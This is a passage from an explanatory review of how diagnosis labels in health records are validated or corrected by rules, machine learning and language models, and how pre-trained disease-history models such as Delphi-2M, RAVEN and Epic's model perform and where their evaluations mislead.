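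### Relabelling with rules

A developer can also build a better label by combining several kinds of evidence from the patient's record. For diabetes, a rule might require a diagnosis code and either a diabetes drug or a high blood glucose result. *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score* describes a rule for type 2 diabetes from eMERGE, an American research network. Chart reviews at three sites found that 98 percent of the patients the rule classed as cases had the disease, and that none of those it classed as healthy did. However, each site reviewed only 44 to 50 of the patients classed as healthy, and finding no errors in 44 charts is compatible with a true error rate of up to 8 percent.

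Rules for identifying diabetes need updating as codes and treatments change. The researchers had to add ICD-10 codes and the diabetes drugs introduced since 2011. They also stopped excluding everyone with a code for type 1 diabetes, because a single wrong code could rule out a real case of type 2. Some newer diabetes drugs are now common treatments for obesity, so a rule that counts a prescription as proof of diabetes could create new false positives.

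For a prediction model, the date of the diagnosis matters as much as the diagnosis itself. *Identifying patients with diabetes and the earliest date of diagnosis* (Makam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) describes a points system designed to find that date from diagnoses, clinical history and pharmacy data. If the date is wrong, a developer could train the model on treatments that began after the diagnosis.

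### Relabelling with machine learning

The model that Yin and colleagues trained on US veterans' diagnosis codes could replace such rules, since it estimates each diagnosis from notes, drugs and procedures. To compare it with the original codes, they picked 100 visits in each of three broad disease categories. In half of them the model was confident that a code was missing, and in the other half it was confident that a recorded code was wrong. A doctor who read the notes agreed with the model in 68 percent of the visits for ear diseases, and in 58 and 64 percent for infections and respiratory diseases. (The text and the table disagree about which of those two figures belongs to which category.)

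The doctor therefore agreed with the original code in about a third of the model's most confident disagreements. Replacing the codes automatically would have corrected many errors but added others. The review also excluded visits on which the model and the code agreed, so it can't measure how accurate either was overall or detect mistakes the model had learned from the codes.

The model predicted death or hospitalisation better than the original codes did (AUROC 0.783 versus 0.724), but this isn't good evidence that its diagnoses were better. A high predicted probability of kidney disease may also reflect the disease's severity, and it draws on notes and prescriptions that the original codes leave out. A fairer comparison would have included a model that predicted death directly from the same notes, drugs and procedures.

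### Relabelling with a language model

A language model can read the notes and make the diagnosis itself. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026) tested this on eosinophilic oesophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. The diagnosis requires both symptoms and a biopsy with many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the biopsy report and gastroenterology clinic notes, then compared its diagnoses with a doctor's chart review for 100 patients, 36 of whom had the disease.

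| | Cases found, of 36 | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis code | 31 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Keyword rules | 27 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Language model | 27 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Code or language model | 33 | 1 | 0.94 |

The language model alone did not outperform the codes, and the combination found only two more cases than the codes, a difference that could be due to chance. The order was reversed in the 200 patients the researchers used to develop the method, where the language model had an F1 of 0.86 and the codes had 0.80. The study is too small to show which is better.

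The comparison also favoured the codes. The researchers counted a code from any time in the patient's history, but they gave the language model only clinic notes from the 60 days before the biopsy. The study included only patients whose biopsy report mentioned eosinophils, so it left out people who had received the code without a biopsy. That group probably includes many false positives. The researchers cite earlier studies in which codes missed more than half of the cases. A newer language model would probably interpret the notes better, but it would still lack the notes that the researchers hadn't provided.

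Ketchem and colleagues then applied both methods to 580 more patients. The codes identified 173 cases, and the language model added another 30. Nobody reviewed those charts, but most of the 30 are probably real, since the language model made no false diagnoses in the first test. Of these 30 patients, 87 percent had trouble swallowing, compared with 33 percent of those identified by code alone, so the choice of labelling method would change what a model learned about the disease. The language model cost 50 to 80 cents per patient and took about 11 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for a clinician.

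### What the chart leaves out

Reading the chart more carefully can correct a coder's mistake, but it can't recover a diagnosis that no clinician made. *Screening and diagnosis of gestational diabetes mellitus in routine antenatal care*, a study from western Kazakhstan, found that 22 percent of pregnant women had a fasting glucose in the range for gestational diabetes, but only 1.1 percent had the diagnosis in their records. A language model that searched the notes for a diagnosis would reproduce the 1.1 percent figure however well it read them, as would a human reviewer who accepted the doctors' conclusions.

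A rule that used the glucose values would find about 20 times as many women, but it could still miss those whose glucose is normal after fasting and rises too high only after the sugar drink. Just 27 percent of the Kazakh women with a known risk factor had the sugar-drink test at 24 to 28 weeks. The rest have no result from it that could correct a wrong label.

Guidelines can create the same gap by design. Tuscany's guidelines recommend against testing women without risk factors, according to *Temporal Trends and Determinants of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus and Perinatal Outcomes*, although many are tested anyway. Cork's maternity hospital also tests according to risk factors, including obesity, age over 40 and a family history of diabetes. If the Coombe did the same, a woman with undetected diabetes and no risk factors would count as healthy in both the record and the diabetes team's database.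 Germaine and colleagues would then have classed her label as validated because the two sources agreed. Their model also used each woman's weight and family history, so it could have partly learned to predict which women the hospital tests.

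## Models pre-trained on long diagnosis histories

Correcting labels one disease at a time is slow, and some developers now train a single model on patients' whole histories instead. The model learns to predict the next entry in each record, much as a language model predicts the next word, and can then estimate the risk of hundreds of diseases. Developers call the learning stage pre-training because it happens before anyone decides what to use the model for.

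### Training on the next code

Suppose a man's record contains high blood pressure at 50, type 2 diabetes at 56, chronic kidney disease at 59 and death at 66. Training turns this history into four questions.

| The model receives | The answer it must predict |
|---|---|
| Male | High blood pressure, at 50 |
| Male, high blood pressure | Diabetes, 6 years later |
| Male, high blood pressure, diabetes | Kidney disease, 3 years later |
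| Male, high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease | Death, 7 years later |

Each diagnosis code is the label in one training example and an input in the next, so a model can learn both to predict a wrong code and to predict later illnesses from it.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, describe Delphi-2M, a model that predicts both the next entry and the time until it appears. It does this by estimating a rate for every possible entry. Suppose that after the diabetes code it gives kidney disease a rate of 0.03 per year and all entries together a rate of 0.50. The average wait for the next entry is then 1/0.50, or two years, and the chance that this entry is kidney disease is 0.03/0.50, or 6 percent. Training tries to reduce

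loss = −log(rate of the entry that came next) + total rate × years until it came.

Kidney disease came after three years, so the loss is 3.51 + 1.50 = 5.01. Doubling the rate for kidney disease to 0.06 would lower the loss to 4.40. The second term penalises high rates in years when the record has no new entries. The loss is the same whether the man was healthy in those years or just didn't see a doctor.

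Some models also learn to predict how care is organised. In *CEHR-XGPT*, Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained one on records from Columbia University's hospital, with separate entries for the type of visit, the type of discharge and the number of days between visits. Gaps of 7 and 14 days were especially common. Diseases don't progress in whole weeks, so the model must be learning partly from how appointments are scheduled.

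### Delphi-2M's data and accuracy

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank and kept another 100,639 for validation. The model predicts 1,256 diagnoses and death. It also receives each person's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking, but isn't trained to predict them. They kept only the first appearance of each diagnosis, so the model can't score well by repeating old codes. They also added "no event" entries at random, about one every five years, so the estimates could change with age during long gaps between diagnoses.

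| Test | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Next diagnosis, in the validation group | 0.76 |
| Diagnoses ten years after the prediction | 0.70 |
| UK Biobank participants, new diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022 | 0.69 |
| Danish residents, new diagnoses in 2017 | 0.67 |

The first two tests compared people of the same sex and similar age. The other two left a one-year gap between the last data the model received and the diagnoses it had to predict. The gap makes these two tests more realistic, because a diagnosis often follows within weeks of a related one, when doctors are already investigating the illness.

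Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as established risk scores. For diabetes, it did worse than a single measurement of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months.

The researchers also used the model to simulate people's lives from age 60. In the first year, about 17 percent of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13 percent when the simulation used only age and sex. After 20 years, the model's accuracy had fallen below 14 percent. Most of what happens to an individual remains unpredictable from these histories, even though the simulations reproduced overall disease rates well.

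### Where the records came from and who took part

UK Biobank collects diagnoses from hospitals, family doctors, cancer and death registries, and participants' own reports, but it doesn't have every source for every person and period. If someone's hospital records are missing, so are many serious diagnoses. Shmatko and colleagues report that Delphi-2M learned this pattern of missing data. For diseases found only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. Septicaemia diagnoses come from hospital records in 93 percent of cases, and the predicted rate of septicaemia was eight times higher in people with any other hospital data.

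Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are usually sicker. The researchers accept that some of the links may reflect true sequences of diagnosis, but conclude that others are artefacts of incomplete data. They don't estimate how much of the tenfold difference is an artefact. They could estimate it by taking some participants who have both kinds of record, deleting their hospital records, and measuring how far the predicted rates fall.

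Recruitment also affected the predictions. UK Biobank mostly enrolled people between 40 and 70. Because they had to survive to join, the data contain no deaths before recruitment and too few cases of cancers that kill quickly. Mortality therefore appears to jump from zero at recruitment, when staff recorded participants' weight, smoking and drinking. A model could wrongly attribute the jump to those entries. To prevent this, the researchers moved the entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later, though they say this probably made the true effects of smoking and weight look weaker too. Participants were also richer, better educated and more often white than the British population.

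### An Austrian model and hospital use

Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026), in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*, trained a model on the hospital records of 7.4 million Austrians from 1997 to 2009. They made two incomplete copies of each patient's history by removing some visits and codes at random, then trained the model to match copies from the same patient rather than to predict the next code. The model summarizes each patient in 32 numbers. Its inputs were diagnosis codes, sex and the time between admissions, but not age.

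The researchers then looked for the main direction in which these summaries differed, before training anything to predict an outcome. They ordered patients along it and compared those at the two ends.

| | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 32.8 | 89.5 |
| Average hospital visits | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Average number of diagnoses | 2.8 | 20.4 |
| Average comorbidity score | 0.03 | 10.1 |
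| Died in hospital, 2010 to 2014 | 0.06% | 8.1% |

A patient's position along this gradient had a correlation of 0.75 with age, 0.58 with the Elixhauser comorbidity score (a weighted sum of 31 types of illness) and 0.52 with the number of visits. The model had therefore learned how old and how ill patients were, and how often they were in hospital, from their codes alone, although it was not trained to predict any of these.

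Ledebur and colleagues argue that the summaries reflect more than the number of visits. They point out that the correlation between visits and the comorbidity score was only 0.454, and that the two changed in partly different directions across the summaries. The gradient also accounted for only 12.1 percent of the variation in the summaries.

The correlation of 0.454 is weak evidence for this because it compares two properties of the patients and doesn't involve the model's summaries. It shows that visits and illness are different things, but not that the model learned anything beyond them.

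Ledebur and colleagues tested the model's summaries more directly by predicting who would die in hospital or receive diagnoses from two new groups of diseases within five years. Age, sex and the comorbidity score gave an AUROC of 0.722, and replacing the score with the summaries raised it to 0.726. Adding the time since the last admission to both versions gave AUROCs of 0.724 and 0.729, so recent hospital contact doesn't explain the advantage.

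No reported comparison included the number of earlier visits, which could matter. Among patients with the same risk according to age, sex and the comorbidity score, those whom the summaries placed at highest risk had averaged 5.1 earlier visits and had an event rate of 60.6 percent, against 3.2 visits and 48.6 percent for those at lowest risk. People who often go to hospital have more chances to receive a new diagnosis there, so some of the gap in event rates may come from the way the outcome was recorded.

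Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison for another model, RAVEN, in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*. RAVEN learned from the records of 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York to predict all the entries at a patient's next visit. The researchers compared it with simple models that used age, sex, race and detailed counts of past visits and codes. For heart failure within two years in people aged 45 or over, RAVEN had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the best simple model. It also did better in the other 11 comparisons restricted by age or sex. This is good evidence that diagnosis histories contain predictive information beyond how much care people use.

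### Forecasting a code and forecasting a disease

A next-code model predicts whether a disease will be diagnosed and coded, not just whether the patient will develop it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded start of a disease is only a proxy for the true start and may come later.

Testing on held-out patients can't show whether a model predicts disease or recorded diagnoses when the same clinical habits produced the training and test codes. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 patients with diabetes, and 100 patients at each will develop kidney disease within five years. Clinic A tests everyone yearly and records 80 of its cases, while clinic B records 20. One model can tell the clinics apart, perhaps from the gaps between visits, and predicts a risk of 8 percent at A and 2 percent at B, matching the rates of recorded cases. Another model predicts 10 percent for everyone, which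 is the true risk at both clinics.

On new patients from the same clinics, the first model's predictions match the number of codes exactly, and its AUROC is 0.66. The second appears to overestimate risk twofold and has an AUROC of 0.50. A developer who relied on this test would choose the first model, which is wrong about the disease. Delphi-2M's predicted rates also closely matched those observed in UK Biobank, but the observed rates were of recorded diagnoses.

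Repeated codes can make the scores even more misleading. Once doctors have diagnosed diabetes, its code appears at visit after visit, so a model can predict many future codes correctly by copying earlier ones. *Risk Horizons* (2026) tested a forecasting method on the MIMIC data. The method predicted 64.6 percent of the diagnoses that patients had already had, but only 8.4 percent of the new ones, which made up 72 percent of the total.

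Gao and colleagues reduced the reward for copying earlier codes when they trained RAVEN. Each earlier appearance of a code halves its weight, so a code that has appeared three times counts an eighth as much as a new one, subject to a minimum weight. A stronger penalty nearly doubled the share of correct heart attack predictions that came no later than the first recorded heart attack, but lowered accuracy across all codes.

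Halving the weights only slightly improved the prediction of new diseases. Across seven diseases, the average AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.780 at two years and from 0.751 to 0.752 at five. These tests excluded patients with an earlier code for the disease, so neither version of the model could benefit from copying it. Excluding those patients does more than halving the weights to make the test fair, but it doesn't correct a first diagnosis that is late, wrong or missing.

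### Larger models and more patients

Epic's first study of such models, *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), found that they predict better as their size and training data increase. Epic has since released a larger version. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) compare it with its predecessor in *Curiosity-0826-4B*. The new model has 4.3 billion parameters, up from 1 billion. It learned from the records of 172 million patients and also receives vital signs and more types of laboratory result.

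The model's predictions of new diseases hardly changed. AUROCs rose by 0.2 to 1.9 percent for five diseases and fell by 1.7 percent for asthma. But errors in predicted laboratory values fell by 18 to 46 percent. The model also became better at predicting which numeric laboratory tests staff would collect at an office visit, with the area under the precision-recall curve rising from 0.421 to 0.521. These predictions forecast what clinicians will do, and a manager could use them to plan laboratory capacity. Nagarathnam and colleagues note that they changed the data, the model size and the training together, so they can't say which change caused any of these results.

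RAVEN's results separate the effects of model size and data more clearly. Training on all the patients instead of a tenth of them raised the average two-year AUROC from 0.755 to 0.780, while models with more than 144 million parameters did no better than smaller ones. In the two-clinic example, though, training on more patients would bring a model's estimates closer to 8 and 2 percent, not to 10 percent.

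### Code hierarchies

ICD codes form a hierarchy, which a model can use to share information between related diagnoses. In *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave one model the first one, two and three characters of each code along with the full code. For S72.001A, a fractured thigh bone, these are S, S7 and S72. A second model learned from a network that linked each code to its wider groups. Using the hierarchy significantly improved results in 26 of 28 comparisons, and the network version also transferred well from MIMIC to eICU, a database from more than 200 American hospitals.

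This should help when two coders choose slightly different codes for the same disease. It helps much less with the errors in earlier sections. The woman with the weak arm could receive a code for a TIA (beginning with G) or for weakness (beginning with R), and the hierarchy places these in separate chapters. The hierarchy also can't supply a missing code. Thukral and colleagues also tested their MIMIC models on readmission within 30 days and emergency admission, so the improvement on those tasks doesn't show that the models predict disease better.

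### Laboratory results

Laboratory results provide evidence that doesn't depend on a coder. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on SickKids records and tested them on 74 tasks, 44 of which involved predicting an abnormal laboratory result. Adding measured values to the codes raised the average AUROC by 0.009, provided that each test and its value formed a single entry.

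Adding separate entries for when staff ordered a test, collected the sample and reported the result raised the AUROC by 0.007 at SickKids, but not when the researchers applied the models to MIMIC. The researchers suggest that these steps differ between hospitals. The comparison can't establish this because the MIMIC data didn't contain the steps. About 70 percent of the entries in MIMIC also had no match in the SickKids vocabulary.

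*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model that uses patients' blood tests over time. Without retraining, it predicted kidney disease with an AUROC of 0.69 in MIMIC and 0.67 in a cohort of patients with myeloma. Kidney and metabolic complications transferred best, probably because blood tests measure them fairly directly.

Laboratory data therefore seem the most promising of these additions, but they still reflect clinicians' behaviour because someone has to order each test. The Boston blood counts showed how much an order can reveal. Epic's new model has a separate entry for the collection of each sample, so it can respond to the decision to test before the result arrives.

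### What transfer to Denmark shows

Their performance in another country is the best evidence that these models learn more than local coding habits. Shmatko and colleagues applied Delphi-2M unchanged to 1.93 million Danes, and the average AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, although the Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. The model usually predicted the same diseases well in Britain and Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76. The Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register, so the gaps between UK Biobank's sources can't explain this success. The register also covers the whole population, not just volunteers.

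Diagnostic habits that the two countries share would transfer along with the biology. In both, people who are often in hospital have more chances to receive a diagnosis, and a vague diagnosis often leads to tests and then a specific one. Shmatko and colleagues say they compared people of similar age in their first test but do not say this about the Danish test, so part of the 0.67 may come from age and sex. The AUROC also does not measure whether the predicted rates were right for Danes. Neither dataset consists of American hospital bills, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model trained on such bills would learn the effects of payment.

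Applying RAVEN, a model developed in New York, to Stanford data is a harder test of differences in coding, because only about a quarter of the Stanford data could be translated into the model's vocabulary. RAVEN predicted new diagnoses of high blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.705, close to the 0.718 of the best model trained at Stanford. The gap was wider for pancreatic cancer, at 0.786 against 0.885. RAVEN learned something that applies at both hospitals, but the Stanford outcomes were still diagnosis codes, so these scores measure how well it predicted recorded diagnoses.

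### What predicting death shows

Predicting death avoids that problem because no coder has to diagnose it. Delphi-2M predicted death with an AUROC of 0.97 among people of similar age, far above its average for diseases. A model that had learned only how clerks fill in records could hardly predict death this well.

But the 0.97 comes from the test of the next entry, so it can include predictions made a few days before death, when the record already contains a diagnosis such as septicaemia. Delphi-2M doesn't use palliative care codes, which helped the MIMIC models predict deaths in the same stay, but the ICD chapters it covers do include cardiac arrest. It also predicted death better than established comorbidity scores in the later test with a one-year gap, which is more useful evidence that it can predict deaths well in advance.

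At the end of an outpatient visit, Epic's model estimates the patient's risk of dying within a year. Its AUROC was 0.921, but the patients were adults of all ages, so age alone would separate many of those who died from those who didn't. Nagarathnam and colleagues also warn that the records can miss deaths outside hospital. A death at home may count as survival if nobody reports it, so the label depends on healthcare more than it appears to.

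If a model predicts death accurately from diagnosis histories, those histories contain real information about health, but the model's forecasts for particular diseases may still be wrong. At clinic B, a model could predict deaths well from patients' other diagnoses and still put their risk of kidney disease at 2 percent instead of 10. A code can also predict survival because of who receives it rather than what the disease does, as with the Finnish incontinence codes.

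For diabetes, UK Biobank would allow a more direct test, because it measured HbA1c in most participants when they joined, whether or not a doctor suspected the disease. Among people with no diabetes code at that time, researchers could check whether those for whom Delphi-2M predicted high rates of diabetes already had raised HbA1c. If they did, the model would have identified diabetes that nobody had yet coded.
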